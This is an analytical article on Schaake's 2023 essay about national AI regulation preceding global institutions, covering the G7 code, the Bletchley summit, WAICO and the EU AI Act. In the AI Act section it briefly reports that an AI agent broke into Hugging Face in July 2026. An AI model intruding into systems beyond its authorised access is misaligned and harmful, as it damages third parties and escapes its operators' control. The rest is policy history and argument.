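# Marietje Schaake's "The Premature Quest for International AI Cooperation"

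## The essay and the agreements it answered in late 2023

*The Premature Quest for International AI Cooperation* is an essay by Marietje Schaake, a Dutch former member of the European Parliament. The American journal *Foreign Affairs* published it on 21 December 2023 under the subtitle "Regulation Must Start With National Governments". It followed about six weeks of intense AI diplomacy, which included a code of conduct, a summit in England and a meeting between the American and Chinese presidents. Several politicians were also calling for a new world agency to oversee the technology. Schaake argued that laws had to come first, because an agency needs laws to oversee and, for the most part, nobody had written them yet.

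Schaake sat in the European Parliament from 2009 to 2019 for the Dutch liberal party Democrats 66, working on trade, foreign affairs and technology policy (Brookings, 2023). She pushed for stricter export controls on surveillance technology, and in 2014 Parliament backed her amendments to write net neutrality (the principle that network operators treat all traffic alike) into European telecommunications law. She then moved to Stanford University, where she was international policy director of the Cyber Policy Center and a fellow at the Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence. By the time the essay appeared, she had also joined the UN Secretary-General's advisory body on AI, so she was involved in the international efforts she criticised.

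The essay depends on the difference between a binding rule and a voluntary commitment. A binding rule is a legal duty that a public authority can enforce, for example by fining a company or banning its product from sale. A voluntary commitment is a promise that a state or company can break without legal penalty. Suppose a developer promises to test whether a new model could help someone build weapons, and then releases the model untested. A regulator can open a case if a binding rule required the test, but if the promise was voluntary, the company probably faces only embarrassment in the press and the loss of customers. Voluntary commitments may still change behaviour, but the company decides whether to keep them.

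### The argument

Schaake first criticised proposals to model international AI governance on existing institutions. UN Secretary-General António Guterres and others had called for an "IAEA for AI", after the International Atomic Energy Agency, which monitors nuclear technology. British Prime Minister Rishi Sunak and the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt drew on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which summarises climate research for governments. Schaake granted that both bodies had achieved things worth copying, but doubted that either model would work for AI.

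Schaake argued that the IAEA, founded in 1957, could monitor weapons programmes effectively only after the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty came into force in 1970, because the treaty contained the obligations that inspectors checked. AI had no such treaty, none was in sight, and several major countries had barely started on domestic legislation. But the IAEA's early start also meant that states had an inspectorate ready when the treaty took effect. The nuclear case is therefore good evidence that a watchdog without rules is weak, but poorer evidence that founding one early does harm.

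Her objection to an "IPCC for AI" was that its planners had asked for so little. The proposed panel would distil research and outline policy options without recommending any of them, and she saw no path from there to a treaty that could restrain companies. She did think an independent research panel would be useful, given how little reliable information companies publish about their own systems. But research, on her account, is one step toward making rules, and the rules are what matter. (The essay contains a slip here: it credits the IPCC with hosting the yearly climate summits, which actually belong to the UN climate convention. The correction rather helps her, since the convention is a treaty and the panel is not.)

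Schaake also noted that governments control nuclear weapons, whereas a handful of companies hold the most advanced AI capabilities and sell them as products. Changing an agency's mandate would not remove this difference. It is probably the best reason for acting nationally before acting globally, though she did not spell out the connection. Companies answer to the courts and regulators of the places where they do business, and a body whose members are states can reach them only through those states.

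Schaake wrote that without binding measures, corporations govern themselves, and she cited the November 2023 clash between OpenAI's board and its executives as a sign of how fragile in-house safeguards are. She also questioned the motives of those who favoured soft rules, calling it "naive at best and deliberately self-serving at worst" to set up bodies that monitor compliance without also pushing for national and international rules. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had endorsed an "IAEA for AI" and warned of existential risk while his company put the same technology on the market. Schmidt had invested heavily in AI companies while advising the US government and recommending corporate self-governance. These are fair reasons for suspicion, but they don't show that an agency would fail, and Guterres, who held no shares in AI companies, wanted one too.

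At home, Schaake first wanted governments to ensure that oversight bodies could enforce existing antitrust, nondiscrimination and intellectual property law against AI companies. Those bodies would need new skills, because an agency that can establish whether a hotel turned guests away because of their skin colour may be unable to find the same discrimination in a booking site's algorithm. They would also need access to companies' data and algorithms, which regulators often cannot see, so Schaake wanted governments to loosen the protection of that proprietary information. "We didn't need AI to understand that discrimination is illegal," she said soon afterwards, making a similar case at an event on the top risks of 2024, as reported in GZERO Media's *AI regulation means adapting old laws for new tech*.

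New laws would have to settle questions that existing laws leave open, such as when data harvesting violates privacy and how people can seek redress when an AI service treats them unfairly. Schaake expected little from a divided US Congress, although she thought American legislation would set an example for other countries. She placed more hope in the European Union, whose AI Act could serve as a template elsewhere and whose market gives it bargaining power. But she noted that the Act excludes military AI, which remains the responsibility of the 27 member states, and that the EU will have less influence over global standards if they disagree about it.

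The essay then takes a turn that its subtitle does not prepare the reader for. Schaake asked governments to build an *international* consensus, straight away, on three subjects:

- **Disclosure.** The law should oblige companies to say when they use AI to talk to customers or to decide about jobs, loans and school places. Legislators should also require watermarks on authentic messages from political leaders once the technology is reliable.
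- **Weapons.** An international agreement should put certain targets off limits for AI-enabled attack. Her examples were cyber-espionage and the spread of disinformation during another country's election.
- **Environment.** AI companies should report their electricity and water use under one global standard, with national governments checking compliance.

Schaake wanted to postpone founding new agencies until there was law, national or international, for them to supervise. She did not want countries to wait until they had finished legislating before talking to each other, since the weapons agreement and the reporting standard are international from the outset. Her position is more defensible than "national first", but it is also vaguer, because she did not say how many countries would need laws, or how similar those laws would have to be, before it was time to pursue a global agency.

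Schaake described two ways cooperation might come about afterwards. Adversaries, above all the United States and China, could find common ground on a few shared worries such as military AI, or like-minded democracies could go ahead with initial agreements on specific parts of AI regulation. She thought membership of an institution would not produce shared norms on its own, and gave the example of the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence, a 25-country forum founded in 2020 that critics called unrepresentative and ineffective. In her view, any form of oversight would need legal agreements that bind the agency and its members, and technical tools for checking compliance, both of which the scholar Elisabeth Roehrlich had identified as the basis of effective nuclear safeguards.

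### The G7 code of conduct

Schaake opened with five events of late 2023 that differ considerably in legal force. Two concerned binding rules. President Biden's executive order on AI included reporting duties for some developers, and EU lawmakers reached a political agreement on the AI Act in early December. In the third, the American and Chinese presidents agreed to hold talks. The other two were the G7 code and the Bletchley summit, both of which she dismissed as "mere pledges".

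The G7 (Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Britain and the United States) and the European Union began work on AI in May 2023 under the name "Hiroshima AI process", according to a Reuters report that Rappler carried. On 30 October, in the *Joint Statement by Group of Seven (G–7) Nations Leaders* (2023), the G7 leaders welcomed a code that the governments had written for companies and called on developers to commit to it, leaving that decision to the companies.

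The G7's *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems* lists eleven actions. Developers should test their systems before and after release, with attention to dangers such as help with biological weapons, offensive hacking and models that copy themselves. They should publish reports on what each significant new system can and cannot do, share information about incidents, and guard their model weights (the numbers a model learns in training) against theft. Where technically feasible, they should mark AI-generated content so that people can recognise it. The text describes these actions as "voluntary guidance", so a company breaks no law by ignoring them. It provides for no fine and no authority to hear complaints, and each jurisdiction may implement the actions in its own way.

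Schaake was right about the code's legal force but a little unfair about its purpose. She treated pledges as a substitute for legislation, but the G7 governments had at least presented the code as a stopgap. They asked companies to follow its actions "while governments develop more enduring and/or detailed governance and regulatory approaches".

The G7 governments also promised monitoring tools. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy countries, launched a reporting scheme for the code at the Paris AI summit in February 2025. Companies that choose to take part answer 39 questions about how they manage risk, and the OECD publishes the answers. *The HAIP Reporting Framework* (Bogen, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reviewed the 24 reports submitted by late November 2025, of which nine came from Japan and seven from the United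 States. The reports were hard to compare because they ranged from 9 to 60 pages and some covered particular models while others covered a whole company. Most answers were "high-level and difficult to verify". Companies described their testing programmes but rarely gave error rates or benchmark results, and most did not clearly separate current practices from plans. Fewer than half of the 17 organisations that had helped to design the scheme submitted a report.

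The same study found that writing a report helped companies sort out internal responsibilities and spot gaps, and that business customers could use the answers when choosing a supplier. The OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework* is now in its second version, which is open to a wider range of organisations. They must submit reports by 1 September 2026 to be included in the next review. Taking part remains voluntary, and according to CADE's *OECD introduces reporting system for G7 Hiroshima AI code of conduct implementation*, the OECD stresses that a listing on its site is neither an endorsement nor a certification. Outsiders can learn something about a company's habits from this kind of monitoring, but it gives nobody the power to change them.

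### The Biden–Xi talks

Schaake wrote that Joe Biden and Xi Jinping had agreed in mid-November to open a dialogue "on the military use of AI". The official accounts do not support the word "military". According to the White House readout quoted by the Carnegie Endowment (2023), a Washington think tank, the two leaders agreed that their governments needed to talk about "the risks of advanced AI systems" and about making AI safer. Carnegie found the Chinese statement even vaguer and noted that the form and substance of the talks were unclear. Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, reported only an agreement to establish government talks on AI (*Xi, Biden agree to establish China-U.S. gov't talks on AI*, 2023).

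A likely source of the confusion is that the presidents agreed at the same meeting to resume high-level contact between their armed forces. Caixin Global's *Xi-Biden Meeting Yields Pledge for Better Military Communications, Anti-Drug Cooperation* (2023), which drew on both sides' statements, listed the military contacts and the AI dialogue separately. The error matters somewhat to the argument because Schaake used military AI as her example of possible common ground between rivals, and her wording suggested that they had already begun to cooperate on it. In November 2024, Reuters reported that Biden and Xi had agreed that humans, not AI, should control nuclear arms, in an article cited in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025). That agreement fits the narrow, security-focused approach she had outlined, although it was an understanding between two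 leaders rather than a treaty.

### The Bletchley summit

The United Kingdom held its AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. Twenty-eight countries and the European Union endorsed *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), which the UK government published. The countries included China, the United States, India, Brazil, Nigeria and Saudi Arabia. New Zealand joined in October 2024.

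The signatories recognised that the most capable AI models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm" through misuse or loss of control. They resolved to build a shared scientific understanding of those risks and to develop their own risk-based policies. They also promised to support an international research network and to meet again in 2024. Nearly every commitment is qualified. For example, countries would collaborate "as appropriate" and recognised that their approaches might differ with national circumstances. The declaration has no enforcement clause, and a breach would be hard to identify.

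A smaller group went further on the second day. In the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), ten countries and the EU agreed with ten companies, among them OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Meta, on the importance of working together to test the next generation of models. Governments planned to invest in their own testing capacity and to share results where it was safe. Britain launched an AI Safety Institute for the purpose. The UK government presented this as a move away from leaving companies alone to judge the safety of their own models. It may have been one in practice, since a public body with technical staff can find out things that a ministry cannot. But the statement does not require companies to hand over their models or give governments the power to stop a release after a bad result.

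Schaake had already objected at the summit itself, as one of twelve signatories of a civil society statement that the AI Now Institute published as *As leaders look to international dialogues, civil society summit attendees urge prioritizing regulation*. Other signatories included the Ada Lovelace Institute, the Center for Democracy & Technology and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience. They asked governments to begin with "real enforcement of existing laws" and then add new ones where needed: compulsory independent testing at every stage of development and use, legal liability and redress for harm, and powers for regulators to impose sanctions. They said companies should not be left to assess themselves. They compared AI with cars, aircraft and medicine, where in their view safety rules had made innovation possible.

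Much of the essay already appears in that statement, made seven weeks earlier, but with a different emphasis. The signatories worried mainly that talk of future "frontier" dangers would draw attention away from harms already happening in workplaces, welfare offices and border control. They set conditions for any international institutions that might emerge from the summit, including unambiguous independence from industry and a mandate that gives outside evaluators access to data, but did not ask governments to delay creating them. Schaake seems to have later added the idea that a global agency should wait for law. The signatories also acknowledged that the organisers had invited only a small part of civil society, and that a dozen signatories could not represent the rest.

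A week after the summit closed, Cuéllar (2023), in *The UK AI Safety Summit Opened a New Chapter in AI Diplomacy*, called it "a major diplomatic achievement". Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar was then president of the Carnegie Endowment, and he disclosed that its staff had helped the British government with parts of the summit. Many of the digital ministers there were the first in their countries to hold such a post, and many attendees were meeting for the first time. He thought the trust they built was arguably as consequential as anything they signed. He also valued the presence of China and large developing countries, South Korea and France's agreement to host the next two summits, and the plan for a scientific report led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, which he hoped would lead to a permanent body.

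Cuéllar wrongly wrote that China, Brazil, India and Indonesia had signed the commitment on testing models before release. None of them appears in the published testing statement, which lists the G7 members plus Australia, South Korea and Singapore. China did sign the declaration, which committed it to less. Getting China to attend the summit was still an accomplishment, and Schaake's essay doesn't really answer the point that governments that have never met are unlikely to agree on binding rules later. She replied only that progress would take more than getting policymakers together, and Cuéllar had himself said that summit agreements would not be enough.

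The essay and the agreements were even closer on science. According to the UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023), the countries at Bletchley agreed to support the report on the capabilities and risks of frontier AI. Schaake wanted to copy only one function of the IPCC, its role as an independent research panel.

Further summits followed in Seoul in 2024, Paris in 2025 and New Delhi in 2026. None is known to have created a duty that a public authority could enforce against an AI company, and the reporting scheme launched in Paris is entirely optional. In January 2026, shortly before the New Delhi meeting, a commentary in the state-owned China Daily described the summits as "largely voluntary and politically cautious". It blamed an "institutional vacuum" and criticized traditional treaty-making as too slow for AI, whereas Schaake had wanted the law settled before anyone built the institution.

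## Plans for global AI institutions and the case against waiting

Nobody appears to have published a reply that names Schaake's essay. But other writers had already considered whether laws or institutions should come first, and the best-known answer was in *Foreign Affairs* before she wrote. In *The AI Power Paradox*, published in August 2023, Bremmer and Suleyman (2023) called for at least three new international regimes and warned that if governments did not catch up soon, they might never do so. Ian Bremmer founded Eurasia Group, a political risk consultancy, and later served with Schaake on the UN advisory body. Mustafa Suleyman co-founded DeepMind and was running another AI company, Inflection AI, when the article appeared.

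### Bremmer and Suleyman's plan

Bremmer and Suleyman wanted global rules because AI is easy to copy. Meta's Llama-1 model leaked onto the internet within days of its debut in March 2023, and open-source teams needed only three years to match GPT-3 with models less than one-sixtieth of its size. They argued that AI safety depends on the worst-governed country or company, because a single dangerous model could do damage everywhere. With climate change, by contrast, each country's emissions cuts help even if others do less. They concluded that there is "little use in regulating AI in some countries" while others leave it unregulated.

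That claim is too strong. If it were literally true, Schaake's programme would be nearly pointless, but a law against discriminatory hiring software protects job applicants in the country that passes it, whatever neighbouring countries do. The argument works much better for a model that helps someone design a pathogen, since a release in one country endangers people in all the others. Bremmer and Suleyman wanted different tools for different threats, including voluntary guidance for some, which is hard to reconcile with their demand for governance without gaps. Many of Schaake's examples are harms that a national regulator can address, so part of the disagreement is about which dangers matter most.

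Bremmer and Suleyman's plan began with a scientific body modelled on the IPCC, which would assess AI's capabilities and risks and give governments a common set of facts for negotiations. Schaake doubted that such a panel would lead to a treaty, but Bremmer and Suleyman thought effective policy was impossible without agreement on what AI is or how much harm it could do. Their point is fair for global policy, although EU lawmakers agreed on a definition of AI for their own law without waiting for a global panel.

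A separate regime would try to prevent an arms race between the United States and China. A third party would propose and police limits, perhaps by applying the inspection methods of arms control to advanced chips and data centres. Schaake's position was close to this, since she too saw some common ground between the two countries on security. Bremmer and Suleyman were not especially hopeful either, because they thought both governments feared falling behind more than they feared the technology.

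The most ambitious part of the plan was a Geotechnology Stability Board to respond to AI crises. If someone uploaded an extremely dangerous model, Bremmer and Suleyman wanted the board to be able to take it down or direct national authorities to do so. They based it on the Financial Stability Board, which brings together central banks, finance ministries and supervisors to look for weaknesses in the financial system. But the comparison supports Schaake's argument, because the Financial Stability Board has no legal power over banks and relies on national supervisors who do. An AI board founded in 2023 would have found few regulators with comparable powers over AI developers. Ordering a sovereign state to take down a model would also go well beyond the Financial Stability Board's powers.

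Bremmer and Suleyman also wanted technology companies to attend summits and sign international agreements, arguing that governments "neither understand nor control AI". States would keep a final veto and guard against regulatory capture, in which companies steer the rules meant to restrain them. Suleyman ran an AI company, so the proposal is open to the same suspicion that Schaake directed at Altman and Schmidt. Yet Bremmer and Suleyman agreed with her that voluntary pledges, including one Suleyman's company had made that July, were no substitute for binding law. A court would normally need a national law or a contract before it could enforce an agreement against a company that signed it, so the plan depends on domestic rules more than Bremmer and Suleyman acknowledged.

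### A model from a country without AI rules

Suppose a company in Country A, which has no AI rules, trains a powerful model. Country B requires safety tests before anyone sells such a model there. B's regulator can keep the product off the market until the company does the tests, and can fine the company if it has customers or assets in B. It can also hold B's own banks, hospitals and employers responsible for how they use the model. If B's market is large enough, the company may decide to test the model for everyone, because maintaining two versions costs more. (The EU's attempt to reach foreign firms in this way is a subject for the next section.)

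B's regulator can't supervise the training because it takes place in A. If the company publishes the weights, anyone can download the model and run it on rented hardware, and B would have to find the users one by one. A criminal in a third country could remove the safeguards and use the model to attack B's hospitals. B's law may make that a crime, but its police may never identify the culprit. B's product rules also don't apply if A's army uses the model to choose targets.

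Something like this happened with Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, when people used it to produce sexualised deepfakes. Just Security reported that each country acted on its own timetable and under its own laws, while Grok could still generate the images for users elsewhere. The article attributed this to a lack of diplomatic channels for a rapid joint response. A network for urgent cybercrime requests already runs around the clock, but only for members of one convention and for certain kinds of police cooperation. A similar channel for AI regulators would be useful and would not require a world agency, but the regulators would need the power to act when a counterpart abroad contacts them.

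A global agency wouldn't automatically do better than B, because A can decline to join. Its advocates face the harder question of what would make A want to join.

### Certification and the supply of chips

In *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023), Trager, Harack and colleagues proposed using trade to enforce AI standards. Their International AI Organization would certify countries rather than companies. To qualify, a country would have to write international standards into its own law and show that it could reliably enforce them. Members would refuse to import products whose supply chains involve AI from uncertified countries, and could also stop selling those countries advanced chips. The idea borrows from the regimes for aviation and shipping, and from the Financial Action Task Force, which lists countries with weak controls on money laundering.

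Under this scheme, the company in Country A would lose customers in every member state and might struggle to buy hardware for its next model. The organisation could also require members to write the trade restrictions into domestic law as a condition of certification. Treaties often fail because each state hopes another will take on the burden of punishing a violator. Here punishment would be the default, and a government that wanted to spare the violator would have to use its political influence to change the rules.

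The standards would be fairly intrusive. In one version, national regulators would license any model trained with more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, any company that trains models above a set scale, and any data centre with more than 1,000 advanced chips. Data centres would have to report customers training such models and refuse service to unlicensed firms.

Trager and colleagues called domestic regulation "not sufficient", but they left nearly all enforcement to national regulators and assumed the leading AI states had already begun to regulate. Schaake could accept most of that. They disagree about timing, because Trager and colleagues wanted a global summit to start the process and governments to settle the agency's structure within six months, while work on the standards continued. They also suggested that a small group of states might go first. This seems a better answer to Schaake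 than Bremmer and Suleyman's, because it explains how an unfinished agency could give countries a reason to legislate.

The scheme does leave gaps, mostly where Country B was already weak. It excludes military AI. Import rules don't stop people from downloading free weights, and a customs officer can hardly tell whether a foreign engineer used an uncertified model to design a machine part. Trager and colleagues also warned that the strict version could collapse if a few key markets left. The pressure would probably work best on small states that depend on foreign chips and customers, and least well on the United States and China.

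In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, the Cambridge researcher Haydn Belfield (2024) proposed a sequence of four institutions, starting with domestic regulation. Companies would notify their governments before the largest training runs, and regulators might later have to approve both the training and the release of models. An international agency would then harmonise and monitor these national systems. A chip agreement would deny advanced chips to countries without a certified system, and the United States and its allies might eventually train frontier models together. Belfield thought this could take decades, but saw the national AI safety institutes and the summits as the beginnings of the international agency.

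The chip agreement matters because it applies to training, which Country B's product rules could not. Its success depends on whether AI has an equivalent of uranium. Roberts, Hine and colleagues (2024), in *Global AI governance*, thought it does not, because AI lacks the same physical bottlenecks in materials. Belfield pointed out that each item on the Nuclear Suppliers Group's control list has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, whereas many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three. They can both be right, because training the largest models takes scarce equipment but copying a finished one takes almost none. Chip controls could therefore delay Country A's company, but they could not recall a model it had already published. Belfield also acknowledged that his scenarios would be much less attractive if better algorithms or distributed training made huge data centres unnecessary.

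### Overlapping institutions instead of one agency

Roberts and colleagues had other reasons to doubt an IAEA for AI, several of them close to Schaake's. People disagree about what AI policy covers and what counts as harm. An agency would need unprecedented powers, including access to private companies' work, and those companies would have strong commercial reasons to capture it. They also thought the older bodies had advantages that an AI body would lack. Governments broadly agreed that nuclear weapons threatened human existence, and the IPCC grew out of decades of scientific cooperation.

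They preferred to strengthen what political scientists call a regime complex, a set of overlapping institutions that govern one subject with no single body in charge. The Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024) gives the example of climate change, where the institutions include a UN convention, a separate treaty on the ozone layer, the IPCC, a fund for poorer states and networks of cities, each with its own members and purposes. For AI, a regime complex would let a few countries cooperate on security while a wider group worked on access to the technology, and neither group would have to wait for a treaty. The drawbacks are gaps, duplicated work and a lack of clear accountability. States can also choose the forum that suits them or set up a rival one.

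Roberts and colleagues considered the existing set of overlapping institutions governing AI weak, and wanted them to align their goals and share more information. They thought the OECD could provide expert guidance for now, ideally at the request of the G20, which is more representative. They drew on the failed Copenhagen climate summit of 2009, after which governments relied less on one central agreement and more on action by states, cities and companies. Yet global emissions kept rising for years after Copenhagen, so the precedent is only moderately encouraging. Their evidence on AI also gives some support to Schaake. All 193 UNESCO members adopted its AI ethics recommendation in 2021, but fewer than a quarter had worked with UNESCO to put its policy tools into practice, and the rest faced no consequences. Better coordination among institutions without enforcement powers would not change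 that.

In *Network architecture for global AI policy* (Brookings, 2025), Kerry, Meltzer and colleagues called efforts to consolidate AI governance "premature and ill-suited". Schaake also used "premature" in her title, but she meant that the laws were missing. Kerry and colleagues thought a central authority was the wrong design for a technology that changes so fast. They favoured a "network of networks" in which duplication provides insurance, since some efforts fail and others succeed. Their example was internet governance, especially ICANN, the non-profit that manages domain names. But nearly everyone benefits when internet addresses work, whereas a company may lose money by delaying a model for safety tests. Kerry and colleagues acknowledged that AI raises much broader questions of public policy than domain names do. They expected national governments to provide much of the response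 to harms such as bias and invasions of privacy, though they considered domestic governance alone insufficient.

### Putting American leadership first

Some opponents of global institutions also oppose the domestic rules Schaake wants. In *The Trouble With AI Safety Treaties*, McBride and Thierer (2025) argued that the United States should refuse binding limits on its AI industry because rivals would cheat and catch up. They added that countries disagree about what "safe" or "fair" AI means, and that monitoring compliance would require access to models and code that companies and governments are unlikely to grant. They welcomed dialogue but complained about the EU's growing body of technology law.

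The point about monitoring is serious and applies to Belfield's agency as much as to a treaty. Their claim that safety agreements will "never bind illiberal nations" is weaker. They accepted that monitoring was possible for nuclear weapons, where the goal was clear and the materials were scarce, and that regime included the Soviet Union. China has also imposed strict rules on its AI companies, mainly to control information, as the Carnegie Endowment noted. So the Chinese government can restrain its industry, though it has yet to show that it would do so for an international agreement.

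*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) makes a friendlier American case for starting at home. It argues that opportunities for international cooperation may be brief, and that the United States is more likely to seize them if it already has a working domestic system. This is a useful addition to Schaake's argument because it explains why domestic rules might speed up cooperation later. But the paper recommends governance by private organisations, which operate across borders more easily than governments do, whereas Schaake wanted public authorities in charge.

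Chatham House, a London think tank, suspects that durable AI governance may emerge only after a crisis. If so, it would help to have regulators in place beforehand, with legal powers and some way of working together.

### The World AI Cooperation Organization

China moved to create a global AI institution without waiting for a crisis or a common body of law. On 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to establish the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026). The founders included Kazakhstan, Laos, Pakistan and Indonesia. Reuters' *Twenty-nine countries sign agreement to establish global AI cooperation body* (2026) also listed Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela, along with ten African and twelve Asian countries. The named signatories do not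 include the United States or any member of the European Union.

Eight more countries, including Iran, Vietnam and Georgia, signed on 30 and 31 July, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). By November, China's foreign ministry counted 38 founding members, according to *China Ratifies Its New World AI Cooperation Organization* (Mchunu, 2026), an independent journalist's post about a ministry briefing. China's legislature had just ratified the agreement, and the ministry's spokesman said China was "taking the lead" in doing so, which suggests that few other members had ratified it yet.

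So far, WAICO's powers look modest. SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* describes a Council that makes decisions and a Secretariat that carries them out. The Council can admit observers and set up working groups. The official accounts mention no power to inspect a developer, fine a company or ban a product, and no requirement that members pass AI laws. The foreign ministry's stated priorities are practical cooperation and building capacity in developing countries. A country could apparently join without changing how its companies train models.

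Bremmer and Suleyman wanted every major AI power inside each regime, with companies as signatories, but WAICO is a body of states that the leading AI power has not joined. Secretary-General Guterres attended the launch and said that "every nation needs a seat at the table", as reported in Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026), but for now many of the nations that matter most are in other forums instead. WAICO looks more like the forum competition that the Carnegie Endowment had warned about. SESEC called it a developing-country counterpart to the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence, which Schaake had cited as a warning.

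Schaake's argument fares somewhat better, since WAICO's founders set up the agency before agreeing on rules, and it has none to enforce. But WAICO is only a few months old, so this is weak evidence, and the organisation may yet develop in a way that counts against her. Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law, raised the possibility that WAICO could produce legally binding principles or guidelines without a further treaty, and thought the UN would then find it hard to ignore them. If the Council did that and members applied the principles to their own companies, the institution would have come before the law.

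## Binding domestic rules in the European Union and the United States since 2023

The European Union has done much of what Schaake asked of democracies, though it postponed a large part of its AI law days before it was due to apply. In the United States, President Trump revoked the few federal requirements on AI developers, and California and New York passed their own laws.

### The EU AI Act

The Act treats AI models separately from the products that companies build on them. General-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT, can perform many different tasks. According to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), every developer of such a model must keep documentation for regulators and business customers, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training content. Developers of the most advanced models must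 also deal with "systemic risks", such as cyberattacks, loss of human control and help with biological weapons. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations.

The Act sets its strictest product requirements for "high-risk" systems, which include software that ranks job applicants, scores borrowers or decides on school admissions. Their makers must manage risks, keep records and make sure a person can oversee the system.

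The Commission's AI Office enforces the rules on models, while national authorities enforce most of the rest. According to *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Wilson Sonsini, the Office has been able to demand documents, examine models and order corrections since 2 August 2026. It can also fine a developer up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Practices that the Act bans, such as some forms of social scoring, carry fines of up to €35 million or 7 percent of turnover.

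The European Commission's *Scope and objectives* explains that the Act also applies to foreign companies if they place a model on the EU market. In the earlier example, the EU would be Country B, with a very large market. It can order a company to withdraw a model from Europe, but not from the rest of the world.

The AI Office has a small staff for this work. In July 2026 it had 145 people, including 34 on regulation and compliance and 38 on AI safety, according to Soares (2026) in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*. The Commission has asked for 38 more in the 2027 budget. Also in July 2026, an AI agent running on two OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, an American platform for AI developers. A European association of small technology firms complained that Europe had responded with "silence". The Commission could not yet fine model developers,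 but it will have that power if a similar incident occurs.

### Delays and amendments

The EU has applied the Act in stages since it entered into force on 1 August 2024. The table compares the European Commission's original dates with those in its *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, which reflects the July 2026 amendments.

| Rules | Original date | Current date |
|---|---|---|
| Bans on certain practices | 2 February 2025 | Unchanged |
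| Duties of general-purpose model developers | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
| Enforcement of those duties | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |
| Disclosure of chatbots and AI-generated content | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged, but existing systems had until 2 December 2026 to add machine-readable marks |
| Ban on systems that generate non-consensual sexual deepfakes or child sexual abuse material | None | 2 December 2026 |
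| Stand-alone high-risk systems | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI inside regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| A supervised testing scheme ("sandbox") in every member state | 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2027 |

The Commission proposed the amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, in November 2025. It took effect on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, six days before the first high-risk rules would have applied. The Omnibus also amended the Act to ban tools for making the kind of images that people had produced with Grok and to widen the AI Office's enforcement powers, according to CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force*.

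The delay matters for Schaake's argument because it affects decisions about jobs, loans and school places, which she had used as examples. A rejected applicant can still sue under discrimination law, but will have to wait until December 2027 for the records and human oversight that the Act will require. The EU has moved faster on frontier models. Schaake and the other signatories of a civil society statement at Bletchley had feared that a focus on these models would crowd out attention to everyday harms.

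Schaake also wanted people to have a clear way to seek redress. The Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive to make it easier to sue for redress, then withdrew it. Members of the European Parliament have called for its revival. *European Parliament Divided on How to Govern AI At Home and Abroad* (Soares, 2026) covers an October 2026 debate in which the Commission defended the withdrawal. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026), Brando Benifei, an Italian member of the Parliament, discusses the gaps the withdrawal left, including the difficulty of dividing responsibility between the companies that make a model and those that build on it.

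### Schaake and the Code of Practice

The Act sets requirements for developers of general-purpose models but gives little detail on how to meet them. The Commission therefore asked independent experts to write a code of practice, and on 30 September 2024 it announced Schaake as chair of one of the four working groups. Her group covered "internal risk management and governance", meaning who inside a company is responsible for a dangerous model and how the company checks its own decisions. A repost of the announcement listed the researchers Markus Anderljung and Anka Reuel as her vice-chairs (IEU Monitoring, 2024). Yoshua Bengio chaired the group on technical safeguards.

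The Commission first planned to finish the Code in April 2025, then in May. It published the text on 10 July, about three weeks before the duties took effect. Two of the three chapters, on transparency and copyright, cover all general-purpose models. Schaake's group and two others drafted the third, on safety and security, which covers only the most advanced models.

Under the safety chapter, a company writes a framework that describes the risks it will accept and who is responsible for them. It tests the model throughout development and, before release, identifies the systemic risks, analyses them and decides whether they are acceptable. If they are not, it adds safeguards and repeats the assessment. It reports all this to the AI Office. The company still sets its own criteria for acceptable risk, but it has to justify them to a regulator that can examine the model.

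Schaake had dismissed the G7 code as a mere pledge. The EU Code is also voluntary, but a company that refuses to sign it must still obey the Act and show by other means that it does. The EU Code is therefore backed by a binding law, which is fairly close to what Schaake thought the G7 code lacked.

The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 full signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta declined to sign, and no major Chinese developer is on the list. Bertuzzi (2025) reports in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* that the US administration accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign. Companies were under some pressure to sign because signatories could expect less scrutiny and smaller fines, but Meta showed that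 a company could refuse.

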